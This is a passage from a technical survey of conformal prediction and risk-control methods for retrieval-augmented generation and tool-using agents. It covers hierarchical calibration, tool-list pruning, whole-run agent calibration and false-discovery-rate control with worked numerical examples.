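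Chakraborty and colleagues pool their snippets this way, and because neighbouring windows overlap, some text appears twice. Their measured coverage suggests the problem was mild on those two collections, but the proof does not account for it.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, repair the guarantee for data that come in groups, such as pupils in classrooms. With queries as the groups, their method gives each of the $K$ calibration queries the same weight, however many relevant snippets it has. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

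$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K+1}\,\hat F_j(t) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\hat F_j(t)$ is the share of query $j$'s relevant snippets with a nonconformity score of at most $t$. The missing weight of $1/(K+1)$ stands for the new query, whose scores are unknown and which the method treats as worse than anything seen. The queries must be exchangeable with each other, and so must the relevant snippets within each query. Coverage for a random relevant snippet from a new query is then at least $1-\alpha$. In the five-query example, the sum can't exceed 5/6, so no threshold reaches 90% and the filter admits everything.

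Equal weights also change which snippets the guarantee protects. Suppose half of all queries are broad, with 30 high-scoring relevant snippets each, and the other half are narrow, with a single low-scoring one. Only one relevant snippet in 31 belongs to a narrow query, so a pooled cutoff can drop all the narrow queries' snippets and still keep 90% of relevant snippets overall. With equal weights and many calibration queries, the cutoff has to keep about 80% of the narrow queries' snippets.

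Lee and colleagues' method is conservative when there are few queries. In simulations with synthetic data and an 80% target, it covered 85.5% with 10 calibration groups and 81.3% with 50. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula under which a 90% target with 10 calibration queries requires a cutoff that covers 99% of the weighted calibration snippets. A simpler alternative is to draw one relevant snippet at random from each query and apply the ordinary formula. In the same simulations, this came closer to the target on average (81.8% with 10 groups and 80.5% with 50), but it discards most of the labels, so the result varies more from one calibration set to the next.

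### Making the query the unit

The other solution is to reduce each query to one number and calibrate on those numbers, as the earliest conformal methods for RAG did. In *TRAQ*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2023) scored each calibration question against the passage annotators had marked as most relevant, then applied the rank rule to those scores to set the retrieval cutoff. They calibrated a set of candidate answers in the same way. If the passage step misses at most 4% of the time and the answer step at most 6%, the final set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. They tested this only on questions for which the retriever had found the passage in its top 20 and the language model had produced a correct answer at least once in 30 attempts, so the guarantee doesn't cover questions on which either failed to do so.

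In *CONFLARE*, Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues (2024) turned the retrieval half into a workflow with a software package. For each calibration question, a person or a language model finds the highest-ranked passage that contains an answer and records its similarity to the question. The cutoff is a percentile of these similarities, without the "+1" correction. They describe no experiment that measures coverage.

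Both methods aim to keep one good passage, but the number that represents a query can encode a stricter aim. In the ten-passage example, the relevant passages have relevance scores of 0.91, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.60. A filter keeps at least one of them if its cutoff is no higher than 0.91, and it keeps all four if the cutoff is no higher than 0.60. For at least three of the four, the limit is 0.79. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, use this intermediate version, in which the user picks the share $\beta$ of the relevant content to keep. Writing $A$ for the admitted set and $R$ for the relevant set, as before, the guarantee is

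$$P\!\left(\frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \ge \beta\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is the same rank argument with queries in place of snippets. Snippets within a query can depend on each other to any degree, because each query contributes only one number. The guarantee is still an average over queries, and it does not cover evidence that the search never found.

The results depend heavily on whether the cutoff is calibrated to keep at least one supporting passage or all of them. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated the filter on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with passages from different revisions of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on another 2,000. When they calibrated for at least one supporting passage at a 90% target, the filter kept at least one for 92.1% of claims but kept all of them for only 45.7%. Calibrating for all supporting passages raised the 45.7% to 91.6%, but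 it also raised the average number of admitted passages from 3.26 to 8.31. Calibrating for at least one passage is probably enough for looking up a single fact, but a question that combines facts from several passages needs calibration for all of them.

Queries can come in clusters too. On FEVER, another collection of claims about Wikipedia, Jenkins and Cardei's filter kept a supporting passage for only 83.3% of claims, short of the 90% target, although they had calibrated it on other FEVER claims. They had taken the claims in the order the dataset stores them. With shuffled claims, coverage rose to 88.6%, which fits their explanation that claims about the same Wikipedia page resemble one another.

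### What a poor score costs

The rank argument holds for any score, even a random number. With random scores, a filter set for 90% coverage keeps about 90% of both the relevant and the irrelevant candidates. A weak score therefore makes the context longer but doesn't lower the measured coverage.

In *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement*, Intrator, Cohen and colleagues (2024) retrieved 2,000 documents per query and calibrated a similarity cutoff to keep at least one relevant document for 95% of queries. The cutoff admitted an average of 9.5 documents on FEVER, which has a corpus of 5.4 million documents, but 846 on FIQA, a set of financial questions with a corpus of under 58,000. A larger embedding model reduced the FIQA average to 459, which is still far too many for most prompts.

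A common cutoff can admit many documents partly because similarity scores run higher for some queries than for others, and the low-scoring queries pull the cutoff down. Intrator and colleagues divided each score by the highest score for its query, then reduced it further for lower ranks. With the smaller embedding model, this cut the average number of documents admitted on FIQA from 846 to 190.5. They also tried a much simpler change, using the rank itself as the nonconformity score, which turns the method into top-k with a calibrated k. This did nearly as well, admitting an average of 259 documents.

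Both changes lowered the measured coverage on FIQA to 92%, from 94% with the raw scores. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the refined scores covered only 89% of queries at the 95% target. Chance may explain some of the shortfall, since there were only 150 calibration and 150 test queries. Intrator and colleagues had also tuned the refinement on SciFact, and the proof holds only if the score was fixed without using the calibration or test data. They acknowledge that dividing by the highest score also hides cases where every document for a query scored badly, so the filter may admit irrelevant documents when it should return none.

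A better scoring model is the more direct solution. Huang and colleagues build one by asking the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to score every sentence of a document four times and averaging the results. Each call includes two labelled example documents that show what counts as relevant. The four calls select their examples in different ways: by similarity of meaning, by variety in what separates relevant from irrelevant sentences, by shared words, and at random.

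Averaging scores across calls helps when the calls make different mistakes. Suppose a document has two relevant sentences, one call scores them 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping both sentences requires a cutoff of at most 0.3 with the first call or 0.4 with the second. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so the cutoff can rise to 0.55 and exclude more irrelevant sentences. If both calls had given their lowest score to the same sentence, averaging could not have raised the cutoff above the higher of the two calls' cutoffs.

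The team tested this on seven datasets, with 100 calibration documents each and 400 random splits into calibration and test data. Coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target on every dataset. The table shows the share of sentences the filter removed when it had to keep at least 80% of the relevant sentences in either 95% or 80% of documents. "One prompt" is a single call with handwritten instructions.

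| Dataset | 95% of documents: one prompt | 95%: four calls | 80% of documents: one prompt | 80%: four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 26.8% | 65.7% | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| PhysioNet (private data in clinical notes) | 15.2% | 61.6% | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| SubSumE (summaries on a given topic) | 5.2% | 44.5% | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| PUMA (medical discussions) | 4.2% | 35.2% | 30.0% | 51.5% |
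| ContractNLI (contract clauses) | 9.7% | 33.5% | 84.9% | 94.0% |
| ECTSum (earnings calls) | 4.6% | 7.5% | 27.2% | 35.5% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 30.5% | 16.8% | 75.5% | 80.3% |

At the 95% level, the handwritten prompt removed almost nothing on four of the seven datasets. Four calls did much better on most of them, but did worse on clinical trials until the team added a longer description of the task. Even with four calls, raising the level from 80% to 95% can greatly reduce the share removed, which fell from 94% to 33.5% on contracts. With 100 calibration documents, the cutoff for 95% is the fifth lowest of 100 numbers, so how much the system must admit from every other document depends on a few hard ones.

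The method needs 150 to 440 labelled documents per task, and it took 2 to 18 times as long as a single prompt when the calls ran one after another. Huang and colleagues measured how well each score ranks relevant sentences above irrelevant ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On HotpotQA, one prompt scored 0.749, the average of four runs of the same prompt scored 0.788, and the four calls with different examples scored 0.839, so some of the gain comes from averaging. GPT-5.6-terra, a stronger model, reached 0.910 with one prompt on a sample of 500 documents, and the four calls raised that only to 0.923. On earnings calls the examples mattered more than the model, since four calls to Gemini (0.516) beat one prompt to GPT-5.6-terra (0.478).

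## How can the guarantee cover other losses, several retrieval stages and tools?

Split conformal filtering counts each calibration example as either a hit or a miss. But many harms are partial, such as when a query loses one of its four relevant passages or an agent fails at one turn of a long task. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the miss with any bounded loss that cannot rise as the rule admits more context. Later work applies the same idea to chains of retrieval steps, lists of tools and whole agent runs.

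### Bounding an average loss

Let $\lambda$ be the admission level, where a higher level admits more candidates. If relevance scores run from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ can be one minus the cutoff. Each calibration query $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of its relevant passages that the rule leaves out. The method picks the smallest level that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad \hat R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda).$$

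If no level qualifies, the rule admits everything, and the method assumes that the loss is then at most $\alpha$. If a new query is exchangeable with the calibration queries, its expected loss at the chosen level $\hat\lambda$ is at most $\alpha$.

With 99 calibration queries and $\alpha = 0.10$, the condition is $0.99\,\hat R + 0.01 \le 0.10$, so the mean calibration loss can be at most 0.0909, or a total of 9 over the 99 queries. Nine queries could lose all their relevant passages, or 36 queries could lose a quarter of theirs. In the ten-passage example, a cutoff of 0.65 would add 1/4 to the total and a cutoff of 0.60 would add nothing.

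The proof compares the real rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the new query's loss. The hypothetical rule picks $\lambda'$, the smallest level at which the mean loss over all $n+1$ queries is at most $\alpha$. Shuffling the queries doesn't change $\lambda'$, so the new query is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The real rule replaces the new query's unknown loss with the worst possible value, 1, which adds the extra $1/(n+1)$. Its level $\hat\lambda$ is therefore never lower than $\lambda'$. Since admitting more cannot raise the loss, the expected loss at $\hat\lambda$ is also at most $\alpha$.

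When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the method reduces to the rank rule of split conformal filtering. The method is also about as tight as that rule. If the queries are independent and the losses don't tend to jump at the same level, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$.

If the loss is the share of relevant passages missed and $\alpha = 0.10$, the guarantee is an average recall of at least 90%, with every query counting equally. This is weaker than keeping all the evidence for 90% of queries, but it still limits bad failures somewhat, because an average loss of at most 10% means that at most 20% of queries can lose half or more of their relevant passages. A system with several such limits, perhaps one for policy documents and one for past support tickets, can compute a level for each and use the highest.

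### Losses that rise and fall

This scheme doesn't work for precision, which is one minus the false discovery proportion. Precision can rise or fall as the rule admits more, as the ten-passage example showed, so the last step of the proof fails.

The rule can settle on a level that only looked good by luck. Suppose there are 100 candidate levels, each with a true loss rate of 20%, followed by one with no loss, and that the calibration results at different levels are independent. With 19 calibration queries and $\alpha = 0.10$, a level qualifies if at most one query suffers the loss, so each of the 100 has an 8.3% chance of qualifying. At least one of them almost certainly does, and the system then has a true loss rate of 20%, twice its target. In the worst cases that Angelopoulos and colleagues construct, the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to 1. Real cutoffs that lie close together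 admit mostly the same passages, so their results are far from independent and the excess loss is probably much smaller.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed its target. With $m$ candidate levels and $n$ independent calibration queries, the excess is at most roughly $\sqrt{\log(2m)/(2n)}$, provided the last level is safe on average. Including a small extra term, the bound for 100 levels is 0.056 with 1,000 queries and 0.018 with 10,000. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 10% with 1,000 queries, a system would have to aim for 4.4%. The paper also proves that no bound for this rule can shrink faster than $\sqrt{\log m/n}$.

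Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest another repair: replacing each query's loss curve with its upper envelope, the highest loss at that level or any safer one. The envelope never rises towards the safe end, so the proof applies to it, and the true loss is never above it. For false discoveries, the safe end is admitting nothing. In the example, the proportions for the top one to the top five are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the envelope only raises the 1/4 to 1/3. But if the first passage were irrelevant, the proportion would start at 1, and the envelope would stay at 1 however good the rest of the list was. The envelope is close to the true loss when the curves are nearly monotone, but can be far above it otherwise.

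Another approach does without monotonicity and treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. In the framework of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, the null hypothesis for a threshold is "the true average loss here is above $\alpha$", and rejecting it certifies the threshold. If the mean calibration loss $\hat R$ is below $\alpha$, a valid p-value is

$$p = \exp\!\left(-n\left[\hat R \log\frac{\hat R}{\alpha} + (1-\hat R)\log\frac{1-\hat R}{1-\alpha}\right]\right).$$

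The method uses either this value or one from a binomial bound, whichever is smaller.

Testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the tolerated error probability $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is often better. An engineer orders the thresholds from most to least likely to be safe before looking at the calibration data, then tests each at the full level $\delta$ until one fails. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. With 400 queries, $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the formula above allows a mean calibration loss of up to about 0.158 under fixed-sequence testing, compared with about 0.129 under Bonferroni with 100 thresholds.

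With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified threshold has a true average loss of at most $\alpha$, which is a high-probability guarantee rather than a marginal one. The engineer can also use the same data to choose among the certified thresholds, for example by taking the one that admits the most context. However, the method needs calibration queries that are independent, not just exchangeable, and it sometimes certifies no threshold.

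### A retriever followed by a ranker

Large search systems usually work in two stages. A fast retriever selects candidates from the whole collection, and a slower, more accurate ranker filters them. The ranker can't recover a document that the retriever has dropped, so the loss at the second stage depends on both cutoffs.

*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit on the loss at each stage. The first loss is the share of relevant documents that the retriever misses. The second is a weighted share of missed documents, in which the $j$-th most relevant document has weight $1/\log(j+1)$. With four relevant documents, missing only the most relevant one gives a loss of 39%, and missing only the fourth gives a loss of 17%.

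Their direct method applies conformal risk control twice to the same calibration queries, first to set the retriever's level and then, given that level, to set the ranker's. The bound on the retriever's loss holds for any number of calibration queries. The bound on the ranker's loss is only asymptotic, so the expected loss can exceed its limit with a finite calibration set, but any excess disappears as the set grows. The single-stage proof does not apply to the ranker because it requires a loss curve that depends on the calibration queries and the new query in the same way. The ranker's curve depends on the retriever's level, which is chosen using only the calibration queries.

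Using separate calibration queries for the two stages gives both bounds at any sample size. This also requires a known retriever level at which no query's loss would exceed the second limit if the ranker kept everything retrieved. Xu and colleagues had to estimate that level from data in their experiments, which weakens the claim. They also built a version based on Learn Then Test that doesn't need this level.

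On MSLR, a public collection of web-search data, Xu and colleagues set the loss limits at 10% for the retriever and 20% for the ranker. The direct method had a ranking loss of 20.06% and kept 57.5 documents per query. With separate queries, the loss was 19.71% with 58.3 documents, and with Learn Then Test it was 17.18% with 60.2. The direct method has no finite-sample guarantee, but it exceeded the ranking limit by only 0.06 percentage points here. Xu and colleagues recommend either the direct method or Learn Then Test.

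The direct method's retriever missed only 0.5% of relevant documents, far below its 10% limit. The team chose the valid pair of cutoffs with the shortest final list, without considering the ranker's workload, so the retriever could send the ranker nearly every relevant document. If the ranker is a language model, it would make sense to consider its workload too when choosing the cutoffs.

### How many tool descriptions an agent needs

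The main concern when limiting tools is whether the agent still completes its task. *TRACE* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the number of tool descriptions directly against lost task success. The goal was to save memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and tool descriptions made up 79% to 92% of the text before the reply. The model reads only the selected descriptions, so TRACE is an admission rule for tools.

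The team used the Berkeley Function Calling benchmark, in which an agent works through several turns with simulated file systems, messaging services and similar software. A turn offers about 28 tools on average, of which the benchmark's reference solution uses 1.7. Keeping only the descriptions of the tools in that solution removed 77% to 86% of the text, and success was 1.3 to 3.2 points higher, a difference small enough to be noise. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen tools instead lowered success by 35.5 to 43.5 points. These figures are for two older open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

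A deployed agent doesn't have the reference calls, so a smaller language model reads the user's message and the tool list and names the tools the turn seems to need, most important first. TRACE keeps the first $k$ of them, where $k$ can be 3, 5 or 8, or keeps every tool. Most of the errors involve steps the user never mentions, such as changing directory before moving a file.

To set $k$, the team compares the agent's success with and without the missing descriptions. For turn $i$ of a task with $T$ turns, let $b_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds with every tool in view and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i(k)$ be the same for the reduced list. The task's loss is

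$$N(k) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(b_i - c_i(k)\bigr)\right).$$

If the agent gets three of four turns right with every tool and two with the reduced list, the loss is 1/4. If the reduced list causes an error on one turn and corrects an error on another, the loss is zero.

This loss doesn't meet the conditions of conformal risk control without some changes. Turns within a task depend on each other, so the team makes the whole task the unit, which leaves 140 calibration tasks with ordinary context and 120 with long context. A longer tool list can also do worse than a shorter one, since one more description may change what the model writes. TRACE therefore uses the upper envelope of each task's loss,

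$$\tilde N(k) = \max_{k' \ge k} N(k').$$

If a task has losses of 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0 at 3, 5, 8 and all tools, the envelope is 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The team takes the envelope for each task before averaging because the proof requires each task's curve to be monotone. For a related, stricter loss with keyword-based tool selection, 8% to 15% of the Qwen curves needed this correction, which raised the average loss by 0.010 to 0.028, a noticeable part of a budget of 0.10.

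At $\alpha = 0.10$, the method chose a shortened list in all four settings. "Corrected loss" is the quantity the method compares with $\alpha$.

| Setting | Chosen $k$ | Text retained | Corrected loss | Loss on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary context | 3 | 16.1% | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| 7B, long context | 3 | 24.7% | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 14B, ordinary context | 5 | 16.9% | 0.097 | 0.071 |
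| 14B, long context | 8 | 25.8% | 0.098 | 0.066 |

The last column comes from a separate check, where the team calibrated on 80% of the tasks and tested on the rest, 400 times per setting. In 9% to 47% of these splits, the calibration tasks could not support any shortened list, so the method kept every tool. These splits have zero loss by definition, which probably lowers the averages. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the method kept every tool in all four settings.

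A budget of 0.10 also allows a large relative loss. When shown every tool, the agents succeeded on only 40% to 50% of turns, so losing 10 points would mean losing a fifth to a quarter of their successes. On the 7B model, the actual loss from the shortened lists was smaller, at 4.7 points with ordinary context and 3.2 with long context.

The result depends heavily on giving credit for repaired turns. Under the stricter loss, which counts every broken turn and ignores repairs, even the tools in the reference calls broke 7.8% of previously correct turns on the 7B model with ordinary context, leaving little of the 10% budget. When TRACE ranked tools by keyword match and used this loss, it had to keep 16 tools and removed only about a third of the text.

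Luo and colleagues also restored the correct state before each turn, so mistakes could not accumulate. In another test, agents continued from their own earlier calls, and the keyword ranking selected the tools. Success over 330 turns fell from 23.3% with every tool to 21.5% with 16 tools and 17.6% with eight. The guarantee doesn't extend to this second setting, which deployed agents face, because the calibration tasks came from the setting where the correct state was restored.

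### Calibrating whole agent runs

An agent may retrieve the wrong document or trust a faulty tool output and still write a plausible answer. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore treats a complete run, from request to final answer, as a single calibration example. Its rule determines whether to accept the run or intervene, not what the model reads. Intervening can mean retrieving again, declining to answer or asking a person.

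Each step $j$ gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, such as one minus the retriever's confidence. The run score combines them:

$$S = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T}(1 - S_j).$$

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a run score $S$ of 0.50. Ten steps at 0.1 give 0.65, so a long run can look risky even when no single step does. If the scores were independent failure probabilities, $S$ would be the chance of at least one failure, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that interpretation.

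The rule accepts a run when $S \le \lambda$. On calibration runs, auditors or automatic checks label every step, and the loss $R(\lambda)$ is 1 if the rule accepts a run that has a fault anywhere and 0 otherwise. (The method also allows partial faults.) Here a higher $\lambda$ can only raise the loss, so the method picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(\lambda)\right) \le \alpha.$$

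The theorem is conformal risk control with the direction reversed. If complete runs are exchangeable, the probability that a new run is both accepted and faulty is at most $\alpha$. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only one loss curve.

A short proof shows what a check of final answers alone can miss. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts the run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U$ be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run is faulty if $U$ or $V$ is 1, so

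$$P(\text{accepted and faulty}) = E[AV] + E[A(1-V)U].$$

Calibrating against visible errors bounds only the first term. Suppose that, of every 100 runs, the system accepts three with wrong answers and seven more whose answers look fine but rest on the wrong document. The measured risk is 3%, but the risk for the whole run is 10%.

The blind spot comes from how faults are defined in the calibration labels, so a better score alone would not remove it. If the labels include upstream faults, even a score based only on the final answer gives a valid bound, though it will probably require more interventions. People may disagree about whether a correct answer based on the wrong document is a fault. It may be harmless for a lookup, but not for a medical or legal answer that cites its source.

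Opoku and Banahene tested the method on simulated runs and on tasks built from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The agents used scripted checks and deterministic tools, with no commercial language model. Retrieval became harder partway through each test, and in some tests the tools also became less reliable. The table shows the share of runs after this change that were both accepted and faulty, against a target of 0.08.

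| Test | Final answer only | Whole run | Whole run with drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain, 20 repeats | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Simulated retrieval and tools, 20 repeats | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| SQuAD retrieval | 0.317 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SQuAD question answering | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| SQuAD agent with a counting tool | 0.355 | 0.229 | 0.055 |

Most of the improvement comes from checking more than the final answer. In the second and third SQuAD-based comparisons that isolate retrieval, checking retrieval alone gave 0.009 for question answering and 0.145 for the agent with a tool, so it was enough only for the simpler task. The drift correction made a large difference only in the last test, where the uncorrected rule missed its target by a wide margin. That failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the runs before and after the change were not exchangeable.

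The successful result in the last row doesn't mean that accepted runs were reliable, because the method bounds the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty. That share can be small simply because the system accepts few runs. In that test, it intervened on 86.4% of runs after the change and accepted 13.6%. If 5.5% of all runs were accepted and faulty, about 40% of the accepted runs were faulty. A rule that accepted a random 8% of runs would meet the target even if every run were faulty.

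A user who receives an accepted answer would want a bound on the failure rate among accepted runs. That rate can rise or fall as the rule accepts more, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't cover it. Learn Then Test can, by computing its p-values from the accepted calibration runs only. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead gives each run a loss of

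$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted and faulty}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted}\} + \alpha,$$

whose average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when at most a share $\alpha$ of accepted runs is faulty. The excess over $\alpha$ depends on the rule's stability. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking that the cutoff moves when one example is removed. The expected loss then exceeds its target by at most $2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]/(n+1)$.

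With 999 calibration runs, $\alpha = 0.08$ and an average $K$ of 5, the excess is at most 0.0092. To get a failure rate among accepted runs, we divide by the acceptance rate. If the system accepts 13.6% of runs, the maximum excess grows to 6.8 percentage points on top of the 8% target. A useful bound for accepted runs therefore needs many more calibration runs when the acceptance rate is low.

For the drift correction, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones in their requests, retrieved evidence and tool calls. With weights $w_i$, the effective sample size is

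$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when a single run dominates. For $m$ candidate thresholds, the rule must keep the weighted calibration loss below $\alpha - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\log(m/\delta)/(2n_{\text{eff}})}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the current risk is then at most $\alpha + L\,W$. Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the weighted calibration runs would have to move to match the current ones, and $L$ is a limit on how fast risk can change with that distance.

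Neither $L$ nor $W$ is known in practice, and the guarantee depends on how well the features describe a run. The sampling margin $\varepsilon$ can also be too large. In the test with the counting tool, the effective sample size averaged 321. With ten thresholds and $\delta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.085, above the target of 0.08, so no threshold could qualify. In a separate audit, the estimated margin for drift and sampling together had a median of 0.675, while the measured risk was 0.003 and the system intervened on 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning that calibration data no longer match the current runs, which seems the right way to use it.

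They add an alarm that can stop a run before its final answer. It multiplies evidence of excess risk from step to step and sounds when the product reaches $1/\delta$. Under their model of acceptable operation, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. This guarantee doesn't bound how many faulty runs the alarm misses.

### An early bound on the answer itself

Two years before these agent methods, *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) bounded errors in the generated text. Its loss is one minus ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's wording follows a reference text. A configuration specifies how many examples to retrieve, how many answers to generate and how different those answers must be.

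For a configuration fixed in advance, C-RAG gives an upper limit on the average loss that holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. It uses the same inequalities as Learn Then Test but solves for the loss level. For example, a mean loss of 0.158 on 400 calibration examples gives a limit of about 0.20 with 90% confidence. To choose among configurations, C-RAG tests them all with the Bonferroni correction and returns those that meet the target.

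Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7b on four writing tasks, such as composing email subject lines and turning structured data into sentences. The limits held on the sampled test sets, sometimes with a gap of only about 0.001. Retrieving more examples lowered the limits. This result doesn't conflict with the evidence that near-miss passages harm factual answers, because the retrieved items were worked examples for the model to imitate. They also prove that retrieval lowers the limit with high probability, but the proof covers a one-layer model that reads each example as a single token.

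C-RAG also covers changes in the incoming requests if someone can state how large the change is. It measures the change by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the experiments, the limit rose roughly in line with this distance and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2.

When C-RAG generates several answers, the loss counts only the best one, so a low limit on the loss doesn't mean that the answer a user reads is good. An answer can also match its reference almost word for word and still be false because one date is wrong.

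## Can a system bound the share of admitted items that are irrelevant?

A coverage guarantee doesn't limit how much irrelevant material a rule admits. Jenkins and Cardei, for example, measure the share of admitted passages that are supporting but don't bound it. Bounding that share requires a different method, because high confidence in each candidate separately isn't enough.

In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) used a neural network to look for molecules active against HIV in a library where only 3% were active. Standard conformal prediction at 90% confidence had the promised error rate over all molecules, yet about 80% of the molecules it selected were inactive. At 99% confidence, the inactive share was still above 35%. As with a fixed p-value cutoff in a mostly irrelevant pool, a 10% error rate allows more false selections than there are active molecules.

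### A p-value for each candidate

The remedy tests the null hypothesis "this candidate is irrelevant" for every candidate at once, and admitting a candidate means rejecting its hypothesis. The calibration set now consists of irrelevant items, whereas split conformal filtering used relevant ones. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are their relevance scores and $s_j$ is the score of candidate $j$, the conformal p-value is

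$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s_j\}}{n+1}.$$

If candidate $j$ is irrelevant and exchangeable with the calibration items, then $p_j$ is a valid p-value, by the same rank argument used for coverage. Without ties, $p_j$ is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$, and ties can only make it larger.

The calibration items have to be irrelevant passages that the search returned for past queries. Random passages from the collection would mostly score much lower, so if they were used for calibration, ordinary irrelevant search results would get very small p-values.

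### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, which dates from 1995, turns the p-values into an admission rule. It sorts the $m$ candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and takes a target level $q$ for the false discovery rate. It then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m}$$

and admits the first $k$ candidates. If no $k$ qualifies, it admits nothing.

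For the ten-passage example, suppose 99 irrelevant calibration passages give the p-values below. The other columns show the limit each p-value must meet. The last column is for the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, discussed later.

| Rank | Relevant? | p-value | BH limit, $q=0.2$ | BH limit, $q=0.1$ | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit, $q=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
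| 2 | yes | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 3 | no | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| 4 | yes | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.027 |
| 5 | no | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| 6 | yes | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.041 |
| 7 | no | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.048 |
| 8 | no | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.055 |
| 9 | no | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.061 |
| 10 | no | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.068 |

At level 0.2, BH admits four passages, one of them irrelevant. At level 0.1, it admits three, dropping a relevant one, so the irrelevant share rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Both shares exceed their levels, but this doesn't violate the guarantee, which bounds only the average share over many pools. For example, the average would be 0.1 if a third of the admitted passages were irrelevant in 30% of pools and none were in the rest.

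The proof is short when the p-values are independent. Let $R$ be the number of candidates BH admits. For an irrelevant candidate $j$, let $R_j$ be the number it would admit if $p_j$ were zero. When BH does admit $j$, lowering $p_j$ to zero changes nothing, so $R = R_j$. The candidate's expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is therefore

$$E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_j \le qR_j/m\}}{R_j}\right] \le E\!\left[\frac{qR_j/m}{R_j}\right] = \frac{q}{m}.$$

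The inequality holds because $R_j$ depends only on the other p-values, so $p_j$ has at most a $qR_j/m$ chance of falling below its limit. Summing the contributions of the $m_0$ irrelevant candidates gives a false discovery rate of at most $q\,m_0/m$. If six of ten passages are irrelevant, setting $q = 0.2$ gives a bound of 0.12.

### Candidates that depend on each other

Conformal p-values are never quite independent, because they share a calibration set. If the calibration passages happen to score low, every candidate's p-value is too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues calculate in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the correlation between the p-values of two irrelevant items is $1/(n+2)$, or about 1% with 99 calibration items.

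BH's bound of $q\,m_0/m$ still holds under this kind of dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a larger p-value for one irrelevant candidate never makes larger p-values elsewhere less likely. Bates and colleagues later proved that conformal p-values have this property.

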